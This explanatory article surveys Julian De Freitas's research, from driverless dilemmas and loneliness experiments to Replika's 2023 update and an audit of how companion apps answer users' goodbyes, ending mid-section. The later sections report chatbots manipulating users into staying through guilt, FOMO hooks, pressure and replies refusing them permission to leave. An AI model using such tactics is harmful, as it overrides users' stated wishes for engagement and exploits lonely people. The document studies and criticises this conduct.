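# Julian De Freitas's research on emotional manipulation by AI companion apps

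## De Freitas's career and earlier research on self-driving cars and attitudes to AI

Julian De Freitas is a psychologist in the marketing unit of Harvard Business School who studies how people use, trust and grow attached to AI products. His best-known finding, from a 2025 working paper with Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp, is that popular AI companion apps often respond to a user's goodbye with pressure or appeals to guilt or curiosity, and that these replies keep people chatting.

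De Freitas has a BA from Yale, a master's degree from Oxford, where he was a Rhodes Scholar, and a PhD in psychology from Harvard, according to the biography in MIT Media Lab's *AHA Speaker Series* (2025), a notice for one of his talks. He was an assistant professor at the time, and Boles (2026), in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues*, calls him an associate professor. He directs Harvard's Ethical Intelligence Lab and has published more than 40 articles. He also advises startups and consults for companies on AI, insurance, ethics and regulation, which is relevant because his findings bear on how regulators should treat companies.

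Much of De Freitas's work starts from the premise that people often treat AI as humanlike and social, whereas they saw earlier technologies as lifeless, and that this changes what they will accept from AI and how it can affect them. He has studied this mainly through self-driving cars and social chatbots.

### What an AI companion is and how it earns money

AI companions, such as Replika, Character.ai and Chai, are chatbot apps sold as friends, partners or confidants. Chai and Replika have millions of active users, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, distinguish these purpose-built apps from general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but point out that people turn to both for company and emotional support. Boles cites a poll in which 27 percent of Americans reported using chatbots,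 including ChatGPT, for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection.

The apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. In 2023, Replika users had to pay $70 a year for the full version to unlock relationships with the bot, according to the blogger giovanh (2023).

All three sources of income give the company a reason to keep people in the app. More time there means more ads. In-app purchases depend on users wanting something extra, which happens more often in a long conversation. With a flat subscription, the company earns nothing more per minute and pays for the computing behind every message, so long sessions benefit it only if they persuade free users to pay and paying users to renew. Winning and keeping subscribers matters a good deal in this market because, according to the abstract of De Freitas's MIT talk, the apps' sessions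 rival those of gaming platforms but their long-run churn, the rate at which customers leave, is high. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the HBS AI Institute, says many consumer AI apps "monetize engagement", where engagement means how much people use an app, in time, messages or words.

This incentive encourages companies to build dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own intentions towards what serves the company. An example is a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. De Freitas began studying dark patterns after several years of research on self-driving cars.

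### The critique of driverless dilemmas

In the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the 2010s researchers adapted the puzzle to self-driving cars, imagining an unavoidable crash in which the software has to choose whom to hit. De Freitas and his co-authors call these puzzles "driverless dilemmas".

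The best-known study of these dilemmas is the Moral Machine, an online experiment from MIT that went viral. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, participants from around the world answered thirteen dilemmas, each a choice between staying on course to save the passengers and swerving to save pedestrians. The experimenters varied the age, fitness and social status of the people at risk, and used the answers to rank whom the public would rather spare.

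De Freitas was still a doctoral candidate when he criticized research that applies the trolley problem to self-driving cars. In *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, Anthony and De Freitas (2019) argued that nobody has evidence of human drivers being forced to choose instantly between two deaths, so programming cars for such moments would make no one safer. They added that a car is unlikely to detect personal details about a pedestrian, let alone their profession. Engineers design cars to track everything around them and to slow down or swerve before they hit anyone. Anthony and De Freitas also worried that publicity about these dilemmas suggests to the public that a developer's ethics will decide who lives.

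The journal article that followed, *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), concluded that trolley dilemmas are too contrived for practical use, are the wrong method for deciding questions of safety, and should not inform engineering or policy. A later review of the field, *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), makes the case more briefly, arguing that trolley problems are unlikely on real roads, hard for a car to detect, and too hard to control or respond to reliably.

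The argument seems to rest mostly on the claims about detection and control. To act on a dilemma, a car would have to recognise in a fraction of a second that every path ends in a death, know who stands on each path, and still have enough grip on the road to pick one. The Moral Machine team conceded that its scenarios assume complete certainty about who is present and what will happen to them. The worry about public distrust has less support. Anthony and De Freitas wrote only that the coverage "may be contributing" to it, and offered no measurement. Anthony was co-founder and chief technology officer of Perceptive Automata, a company that made software for self-driving cars, and so had a business interest in public trust.

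De Freitas then proposed something to put in the dilemmas' place. In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), he, Andrea Censi, Bryant Walker Smith and three others started from an oddity of the driving test. A human who passes it has shown very little, and the examiner trusts ordinary common sense to cover the rest. A car has no such common sense unless engineers build it in, so the authors want regulators to test for it as part of testing the rules of the road. The technology writer Gaskell lists the six qualities they look for, under the acronym SPRUCE:

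- Safe: the car does not harm others or expose them to unreasonable risk.
- Predictable: people can anticipate its manoeuvres from its past behaviour.
- Reasonable: it does not offend people's sense of logic or justice.
- Uniform: it treats similar situations alike.
- Comfortable: the ride is smooth, physically and psychologically.
- Explainable: its behaviour fits an accessible story of cause and effect.

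The test cases would be ordinary situations, such as a parked van blocking the lane beside a solid centre line. A car that never crosses the line will stay stuck behind the van, while a sensible driver checks for traffic and goes round. The researchers say the car needs a hierarchy of preferences, perhaps with safety first, road rules second and the flow of traffic third, and a sense of when to break a rule and by how much. Another of their examples concerns how people interpret a car's movements. If a car slows near a crossing, a pedestrian may wrongly assume that it has seen them and is giving way.

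This is closer to what an engineer or a licensing authority could use, but it is still a framework, and the paper describes its treatment as "high level". Someone would still have to decide how much discomfort a gain in safety is worth and whose sense of justice counts as reasonable.

Defenders of dilemma research have two replies. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan argued in 2016, in an article that Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* presents for students, that with millions of self-driving cars on the road, even very improbable events will happen. The second reply is that the software would contain some rule for these events even if they never happened. The number of cars makes no difference if a car cannot detect the dilemma it is in. But the second reply is harder to answer, because a car that brakes in its lane whatever lies ahead also distributes harm,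 even if nobody meant it to.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling made the other reply, naming De Freitas. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), Keeling grants for the sake of argument that cars will never meet a trolley case, but denies that this makes the cases irrelevant. No gas is ideal, but we can still learn something true about real gases from the ideal gas law. Similarly, an idealised case can isolate one feature of an action and show whether it matters morally.

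Keeling then discusses a sentence in an early draft of *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, which named avoiding harm as the main safety goal for any driver. If harm were all that mattered, he argues, a surgeon ought to kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Almost everyone rejects that, although most people accept steering the trolley away from the five. In his traffic version, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and a self-driving car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist. Minimising harm would require this, yet braking is surely permissible. Keeling concludes that doing harm differs from allowing it, and he thinks car designers ought to know that.

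He also answers the objection about certainty. On the standard theory of choice under risk, a car should take the action with the highest expected utility, Σ cr(ω)·u(x), where cr(ω) is its confidence that the world is in state ω, and u(x) is the moral value of the outcome x that the action would have in that state. Uncertainty enters through cr. Trolley cases are meant to help settle u, which someone has to do however uncertain the car is.

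Keeling disagrees with De Freitas less than his title suggests. He agrees that trolley cases will not make cars better at avoiding crashes, and compares this complaint to criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. He also accepts that cars cannot run the crash algorithms that some philosophers have built on such cases. But he reads his opponents uharitably, because someone can call harm avoidance the main *safety* goal without believing that nothing else matters morally. De Freitas's criticism therefore holds for engineering. His broader claim, that the dilemmas should not inform policy at all, is more doubtful, because one of his own six criteria appeals to people's sense of justice, and thought experiments are one way to find out what people consider just.

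Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, still asked whether the comparison with the trolley problem helps people concerned with real crashes. Experimenters have since begun to collect moral judgments in more lifelike settings, such as the traffic simulations in *Goodness behind a wheel*.

### Why people resist AI tools

In 2023 De Freitas and three colleagues reviewed research on why people turn down machines, such as self-driving cars, that might serve them well. The review appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and in 2025 he presented the same ideas to managers in *Harvard Business Review*. The team sorted the resistance into five barriers, which Pursuit's *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI* presents for a general audience. People see AI tools as opaque because they cannot tell how a tool reached its answer. They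 also see them as emotionless, and so unfit for tasks that seem to call for feeling, and as rigid, unable to learn from a mistake or adjust to one person's circumstances. They see tools that act without supervision as too autonomous and a threat to their own control. Some people also object simply because the tool is not human.

Self-driving cars illustrate two of these barriers, autonomy and opacity. Gaskell attributes their slow arrival partly to people's reluctance to give up control of their vehicles. A passenger may also be unable to tell why the car has just braked. Explainability, the last of the SPRUCE qualities, addresses this opacity. De Freitas and his co-authors also wanted manufacturers to be open about the safety problems they had not yet solved. They expected consumers to trust a company that could show it was transparent, vigilant and still improving, though this was a prediction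 rather than an experimental result.

The objection that AI is not human seems harder to overcome. De Freitas and his colleagues noted that people resist even humanoid tools, so a humanlike appearance does not remove the objection. Culture may matter more, and in 2023 the team suggested that this resistance is weaker where people believe objects can have a spirit or soul.

The five categories sort other people's experiments and do not measure how much each barrier affects someone's decision about whether to use a particular tool. Some categories have also become more dated than others. If 27 percent of Americans now discuss personal matters with chatbots, many people no longer find AI too emotionless to confide in.

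### From cars to chatbots

The 2023 team had noticed that many people spontaneously credit AI tools with something like human consciousness, and suggested that encouraging this might make them warm to the technology. Companion apps do encourage it. They present themselves as having feelings and caring about one particular user, which lowers several of the five barriers at once. De Freitas's work on cars had dealt with people who trust a useful machine too little, but companion apps also raise the worry that people will trust them too much.

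De Freitas came to study companion apps through business teaching. In 2022 he published a teaching case on Replika, in which students discuss how the startup should make money from its chatbot. His page in an index of computer-science papers, *Julian De Freitas*, lists work on a physics simulator in 2020, two papers on AI companions in 2024 (one on loneliness and one on an app update at Replika), and the study of emotional manipulation in August 2025.

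These studies repeatedly use preregistration and mediation analysis. In preregistration, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that they cannot later present a chance pattern as a prediction. Mediation analysis tests statistically whether an effect occurs through a measured feeling, such as curiosity. In its simplest form, researchers estimate how much a message raises curiosity (*a*) and how strongly curiosity is associated with staying in the chat among people who saw the same message (*b*). They take the product *a × b* as the part of the effect that occurs through curiosity. The estimate of *a* is trustworthy because the experimenter assigns the messages at random. Curiosity is not randomly assigned, so *b* is only a correlation, and some other trait, such as a talkative temperament, could explain both the curiosity and the staying.

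## How companion apps ease loneliness and how app updates cause grief

De Freitas got the idea for his loneliness research from Replika's investors. While he was working on the Replika teaching case in 2022, they told him that the app made users less lonely, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. He built his own chatbot on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, talked to it for 15 minutes a day, and noticed that he felt better afterwards.

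He and three colleagues then tested whether this holds for other people. They first reported the results in a working paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). The 2026 journal version, under the same title, renumbered the studies and extended the last one. In the experiments, participants rated their loneliness on 100-point scales, with items such as "I feel left out".

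### The loneliness experiments

In Study 1, the researchers used a language model to find mentions of loneliness in app-store reviews. In the 2024 data, 19.5 percent of Replika's 14,440 reviews mentioned it, compared with 0.4 percent of ChatGPT's. Replika reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave 4.73 stars on average, while the others gave 3.96. This is weak evidence that the apps ease loneliness. The researchers acknowledge that lonely people may rate a companion more generously whether or not it helps them. People the app didn't help may also have stopped using it without writing a review.

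The working paper also included conversation logs from Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Users explicitly mentioned loneliness in about 5 percent of 3,201 conversations. Those conversations lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the rest, so users who talked about being lonely were also unusually engaged.

Study 2 was the first experiment. Online participants spent 15 minutes chatting with a bot named Jessie, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. A further group chatted with Jessie while believing that she was human. The 2024 figures for loneliness were:

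| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness by a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25), which researchers usually call a small effect. Talking to a person had almost the same effect (*d* = 0.24), so the abstract describes the chatbot as "on par only with interacting with another person".

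The other person in the comparison was a randomly paired online worker typing in a chat window, and a friend might have helped more. The groups of about 50 were also too small to establish that the chatbot and the person were equally effective. The YouTube group's three-point drop narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .064), so the chatbot's advantage over videos is less certain than its advantage over sitting alone. The team excluded 305 of 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when the team included them.

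Participants had predicted beforehand how they would feel. The chatbot group expected to score 44 on a combined measure of loneliness and disconnection but scored 34 (*d* = 0.47). People who chatted with a human predicted their feelings fairly accurately. YouTube viewers, like the chatbot group, were too pessimistic, so the mistake isn't unique to AI.

In the week-long Study 3, 314 of the people who finished chatted for 15 minutes every day with a more capable Jessie, which ran on GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations. Another 362 only reported their loneliness once a day, and 246 predicted how a week of chatting would affect them. Averaged over the week, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it (*d* = 0.20). On four of the seven days, users were significantly less lonely after chatting than those who only reported their loneliness. Those who predicted the effect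 expected an average drop of 4.4 points, a little less than the actual 5.9, but this difference was significant only when the researchers pooled all seven days.

The relief doesn't seem to have built up over the week. Loneliness declined gradually among chatbot users, but it declined at least as fast among people who never used the chatbot. The team suggested that the daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring. The 2024 abstract said that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", but the published one describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the data better. De Freitas made the effect sound larger in a *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by To Vima, by giving the reduction as 16 percentage points. It was about 6 points on the scale, or 16 percent of the starting level.

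In Study 4 the researchers tested what produces the relief. They assigned 1,381 people to the caring Jessie, to an unemotional general assistant, or to a bot that could only handle sums, unit conversions and grammar. All three ran on the same model, with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the limited bot. Participants also rated how heard they felt, with items such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". Jessie scored 71, the assistant 25 and the limited bot 12.

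In a mediation analysis, feeling heard accounted for about 6 points of Jessie's advantage over the assistant. The bot's perceived competence, such as keeping track of the conversation, accounted for much less. The experiment is good evidence that a warm manner matters, since only the bot's instructions and presentation differed. It is less clear that feeling heard is the reason, because participants rated the bot and their own loneliness in the same sitting, and someone who has just cheered up may credit the bot with more understanding.

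Asking people about loneliness before a chat could influence the result, so the researchers dropped the first questionnaire in the final study (Study 5 in the journal version). In the 2024 version, with 713 people, those who had talked to Jessie scored 25.6 for loneliness afterwards, and users of the limited bot scored 36.9 (*d* = 0.40). The journal version adds that neither distraction nor opening up about oneself is enough to explain the benefit. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a report on a seminar De Freitas gave, mentions that the chatbot also outperformed journaling and that the loneliest people benefited most.

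### Longer trials and heavier use

These experiments measured people's feelings minutes after a chat with a bot that the researchers had designed to be kind. Some people use companion apps for months, and other teams have studied what happens to heavy users over longer periods.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial they ran for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did the time people spent socialising. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether it caused either change.

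In the best-known result, people who spent more time per day with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so a bad month may have made some people both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot, without the chatbot making anything worse. The comparison between conversation topics gives firmer evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (β = 0.03), though they were also less dependent on the chatbot. Most participants had never used a companion app, and average use was only about five minutes a day.

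For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.ai, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. The Stanford-led paper came out in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Their measure of well-being covered loneliness along with life satisfaction, mood, social support and belonging.

More intense use of chatbots was associated with higher well-being (β = 0.27). But the 12 percent of users who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower well-being than other users with the same intensity of use (β = −0.48, 95% CI −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among those who used chatbots more intensely and those more willing to share personal matters with them. Both patterns appeared when the researchers identified companionship by users' stated main purpose, but not when they inferred it from users' descriptions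 of the relationship. The intensity pattern didn't appear in the chat logs either.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a one-time survey cannot show whether companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy or unhappy people seek it out. A Stanford HAI news item, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), went further and linked intense use among people with small social networks to poor well-being. But in the paper's own model, the link between intense use and *higher* well-being was stronger for people with few close contacts. The researchers did find that such people were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and found no sign that this made up for their lack of friends.

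Neither paper contradicts De Freitas's experiments, because they measure something else. A person can feel better after every chat and still be lonelier at the end of the month if the chats replace time with friends. Zhang, speaking to Stanford HAI, compared AI companionship to a "social snack". In De Freitas's Study 3, people who sent more messages had slightly larger drops in loneliness after a session, while in the MIT trial heavier users ended up lonelier.

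A trial at the University of British Columbia comes closer to contradicting De Freitas's findings on loneliness. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive bot or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among those who texted a student and by about 2 percent in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

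This trial challenges the idea that a chatbot is as good as a person, at least for new students, who might become friends with the stranger. It is still compatible with the momentary effect. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that the bot's users felt less negative right after chatting, but these improvements did not add up to less loneliness.

Evidence over still longer periods is mixed. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a study of very lonely students in China in which Replika users were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months. But in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) describes a twelve-month study of adults in four countries in which lonely people turned to chatbots, and this may have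 deepened their loneliness. De Freitas has good evidence for short-term relief, but nobody has shown that companion apps reliably make people less lonely in the long run.

### The Flourish trial

De Freitas also co-authored a longer trial of an app with a different purpose, Flourish. It is a well-being app whose chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel and suggests activities such as journaling, taking a walk or complimenting a friend. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app at least twice a week or join a waiting list. De Freitas advises the company and owns shares in it, and two of his co-authors work there.

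After six weeks, the app group reported more positive feelings than the waiting list (*d* = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups, as expected when students settle into a semester, and fell slightly faster among app users (β = −0.03). App users also showed small advantages in belonging, resilience and mindfulness. The researchers found no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress, which they attribute partly to the students being a non-clinical group and partly to light use of the app.

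Several of the positive results only just reached statistical significance, and the waiting list is a weak comparison. Students who know they have received a new well-being app may report feeling better because they expect to, or because somebody is paying attention to them. Comparing the app with another app or a daily diary would have helped rule this out, and Cachia and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Even if the benefits are real, they can't easily be generalized to Replika or Character.ai, because Flourish is designed to steer users towards other people.

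### Replika's 2023 update and identity discontinuity

The participants in the loneliness experiments were new to the bot and used it for a week at most. In his research on Replika, De Freitas studied people who had formed a relationship with a companion, and what happened when the company changed that companion.

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted now answered, "Let's change the subject." Reddit users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

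In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) attribute the reaction to identity discontinuity, the user's sense that an updated companion is no longer the same individual. The idea draws on Derek Parfit's thought experiments about which changes a person could survive, and on later studies in which psychologists put similar cases to the public. People tend to think that a change in moral character alters who someone is more than a loss of memories does. Relatives of people with neurodegenerative disease show the same pattern. A companion that goes from affectionate to cold overnight has changed in the way people treat as most important to identity.

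The team argues that users become attached to the companion, see the update as replacing it, and then grieve for the original. The first two studies are about attachment. In Study 1, the team surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit, who rated eight relationships, from a stranger to a close relative, on satisfaction, social support and closeness. Users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. In Study 2, users expected to mourn the loss of their Replika more than the loss of any other technology.

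The survey participants were volunteers from Replika forums, where devoted users gather. De Freitas and his co-authors don't claim that these users represent the general public, and consider a niche group worth studying for its own sake. In Study 2, people only predicted how they would mourn, and De Freitas's loneliness research shows that people can misjudge how they will feel about a chatbot.

The update let the team study actual reactions. In Study 3, they compared Reddit posts from before and after it and found expressions of mourning and worsening mental health. People with poor mental health may be more likely to download a companion app in the first place, which weakens most surveys of users but can't explain a sudden change on the day of an update. However, users may have been angry at losing something they had paid for, rather than grieving for someone.

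De Freitas and colleagues also ran controlled experiments to test why updates cause harm. In Study 4, they tested whether the chance to restore the old companion reduces the harm, as their theory predicts. The test is useful to companies, but restoring the companion also restores the missing feature, so it doesn't fully separate the effects of losing each. For Study 5, on improvements, they reasoned that even a useful new ability could hurt users if it damages the relationship. For example, a companion that can interact with many users might make each feel less special. They expected the same reaction if a companion became colder, with no change to its sexual behaviour.

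ChatGPT users protested in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model whose warmth many people liked. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so a company may upset attached users even if it never marketed a companion. But some of the people who complained may have objected only because the new model did their work less well.

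### Attachment and the appearance of need

Identity discontinuity explains why an update can feel like a loss, but it takes the bond for granted. In a working paper from May 2026, De Freitas explains the bond by attachment theory, which John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed to describe how infants relate to their caregivers and which psychologists later extended to adult couples. It recognises an attachment by four markers:

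- Proximity seeking: a person wants to be near the other and keeps returning.
- Safe haven: they turn to the other for comfort when distressed.
- Secure base: the other's support gives them the confidence to explore the world.
- Separation distress: they suffer when the other is absent or lost.

The evidence for these markers in AI companionship is uneven. The Replika update is the clearest case of separation distress. Many Character.ai users treat their chatbots as a safe haven, since they sought emotional or social support in 80 percent of the sessions they donated to Zhang and her colleagues. It is more doubtful that companions serve as a secure base. If they gave people the confidence to go out and meet others, heavy users should socialise more, but in the MIT and OpenAI trial heavy users socialised less.

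De Freitas adds that companions appear to need care. An infant only receives care, but a companion app can put the user in the role of caregiver too by presenting itself as lonely, hurt or eager for attention. Earlier research on Replika, which both Fang and colleagues and Zhang's team cite, supports this. Some users saw the chatbot as having emotions and needs that they had to look after, and researchers linked this sense of obligation to emotional dependence and harm to mental health. The obligation may also make it harder to leave an ordinary chat when the app responds to a goodbye as though the user were abandoning it.

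## How companion apps respond when users say goodbye

When a user types "I'm heading off now" instead of just closing the app, the chatbot has a chance to reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the August 2025 working paper by De Freitas and two co-authors, examines how popular apps respond to these goodbyes. De Freitas explained in Karpas's podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that they chose this moment because a goodbye makes it clear that the user wants to leave.

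The team first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. In three sets of conversations, users did so 23.2, 11.5 and 11.8 percent of the time, and more often after long chats. Most conversations therefore end without a goodbye that the chatbot could answer with a manipulative farewell, an emotionally loaded reply that works to delay the user's exit. The paper's discussion section gives the rate as "nearly a quarter" of users, which matches only the highest figure.

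### The audit of six apps

For the audit, OpenAI's model GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "It's time for me to head out." They did this 200 times on each of six apps. Every conversation started afresh, with a new profile on Replika, for instance, or a randomly chosen popular character on PolyBuzz, Talkie or Character.ai. Two of the authors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

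- Premature exit: the reply makes the user feel they are leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?").
- Emotional neglect: it implies that leaving hurts the companion ("Please don't leave, I need you!").
- Emotional pressure to respond: it demands an answer ("Wait, what? You're just going to leave?").
- Fear of missing out, or a FOMO hook: it hints at something the user will miss by leaving ("before you go, I want to say one more thing").
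- Physical or coercive restraint: it describes holding the user back, or refuses them permission to go ("No, you're not going").
- Ignoring the goodbye: the chatbot carries on as though the user had not sent one.

PolyBuzz sent manipulative farewells in 59 percent of its conversations and Talkie in 57 percent. The rate was 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. Flourish, the student well-being app, sent none. Premature exit was the most common tactic, at 34 percent of the manipulative replies.

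De Freitas and his co-authors report that an average of 37.4 percent of replies were manipulative, or 374 out of 1,000. This leaves out Flourish, a well-being app, which would lower the average to 31.2 percent. Leaving it out is reasonable if the question is how apps sold as friends or partners behave. But the abstract gives the 37 percent figure alongside a total of 1,200 farewells, which includes Flourish.

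The abstract calls the goodbyes in the audit "real farewells". The replies came from live apps, but a language model wrote the user's side of the conversation and the goodbyes came from a list. The apps sent manipulative replies after only four exchanges, which suggests that they do so by default, even without a long relationship. The audit didn't test how the same apps treat someone who has used them for months.

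The research also can't show whether the companies intended these replies. De Freitas and his co-authors leave open whether the replies come from training, come from developers' instructions to the model, or are a side effect that the designers may not know about. A side effect is plausible. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often protest when someone leaves, and a popular role-play character may be possessive because its creator wrote it that way.

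*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, takes Flourish's 0% rate of manipulative farewells as evidence that manipulation is a design choice. That rate shows that a chatbot can do without such farewells, but it is weaker evidence about the other companies' choices because Flourish is a different kind of product. The difference in rates between PolyBuzz and Chai is more informative because both apps offer companionship. However, Chai and Flourish had the lowest rates, and they were also the only apps whose conversations De Freitas's team started through a programming interface.

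Cachia and colleagues disclose that De Freitas has a stake in Flourish, so he also has a financial interest in this comparison. Biased coding is unlikely to explain a result as clear as 0 out of 200, and the two coders agreed completely about Flourish. His stake is more of a concern for the choice of Flourish as the audit's only example of a well-designed app.

### How much longer people stayed

The team then ran an experiment with 1,161 online participants to test whether such replies keep people chatting. Each person talked for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 chatbot, again named Jessie, that imitated the style of companion apps. A pop-up then told them the required time was over and asked them to send one of three goodbyes. Jessie answered with a scripted reply that the researchers had assigned at random. Some people got a neutral farewell wishing them a calm and peaceful day, and the rest got one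 of five tactics from the audit (the team did not test ignoring the goodbye). Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

These are the averages after the goodbye:

| Jessie's reply | Messages | Seconds | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| FOMO hook | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
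| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

All five tactics increased all three measures, and because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the replies must have caused the difference. The paper's headline claim, that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14x", comes from the message count for FOMO hooks, which added 3.37 messages to a baseline of 0.23. The multiple is large because people who got a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing. People who got a FOMO hook sent, on average, fewer than four messages of about five words each and left after 98 seconds.

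The tactics other than FOMO hooks produced four to seven times as many messages as the neutral farewell. Users are also more likely to encounter them, since FOMO hooks made up 15.5 percent of the manipulative replies in the audit, or about 6 percent of all farewells on the five apps that used manipulation. Part of the effect of FOMO hooks is built in, because a chatbot that offers to say one more thing usually has to wait for the user to write back.

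Participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to. Someone who has to catch a bus may ignore a FOMO hook that a participant with nothing else to do would follow up. But online workers have a reason to finish quickly and start another paid task, and the researchers told them only afterwards that they would be paid for the extra minutes. It is hard to tell whether the experiment makes the effect look larger or smaller than it is in ordinary use.

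### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's farewell, and how interested they had been in continuing for enjoyment. The team used mediation analysis to test which of these feelings could explain the extra engagement.

Curiosity explained the effect of FOMO (fear of missing out) hooks on all three measures of engagement, as people wanted to know what the chatbot was holding back. With messages that used emotional neglect, curiosity worked in the opposite direction, perhaps because a needy chatbot put people off.

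For every tactic, anger helped explain why users sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they stayed longer. De Freitas and his co-authors interpret this as reactance, the anger and resistance people feel when they think their freedom is being restricted. An annoyed user types a quick protest, such as "You can't stop me", and leaves. A company that tracks engagement only by message counts could mistake these protests for interest in the app.

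Neither guilt nor enjoyment helped explain why the replies kept people in the chat. The team had expected guilt to play no part, since people rarely feel they owe much to someone they met 15 minutes ago. The enjoyment result is central to the argument that the replies are manipulative, because it shows that people stayed without having a better time.

A second experiment tested this further with 1,160 people and, unlike the first, used a nationally representative American sample. Participants chatted with Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes and then got a neutral farewell or a FOMO hook. The hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked equally well after short and long chats. A FOMO hook therefore needs very little rapport, but the experiment did not test how it works in relationships that have lasted several months.

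Curiosity accounts for less of the effect than the paper's summary suggests. In this second experiment, the mediation analysis attributed only 6 or 7 seconds and about a quarter of a message to curiosity. The hook's overall effect was nearly as strong as in the first experiment, where it added 82 seconds and more than three messages. Curiosity was also closely correlated with enjoyment (*r* = 0.74), so the two are hard to separate statistically. The claim about enjoyment is better supported by the simple comparison of averages.

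Politeness may also partly explain why people kept writing after saying goodbye. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people from the first experiment had done so. In 43 percent of them the person answered politely, and in 75 percent they repeated that they were leaving. Some stayed courteous even after Jessie "grabbed" them by the arm, and one offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less patient, and one wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The questionnaire had no questions about politeness, so the researchers could not test this explanation in their mediation analysis.

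### Which tactics cause a backlash

One participant in the first experiment posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where other users called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". One user compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. The posts prompted the team to study whether such replies could harm the company.

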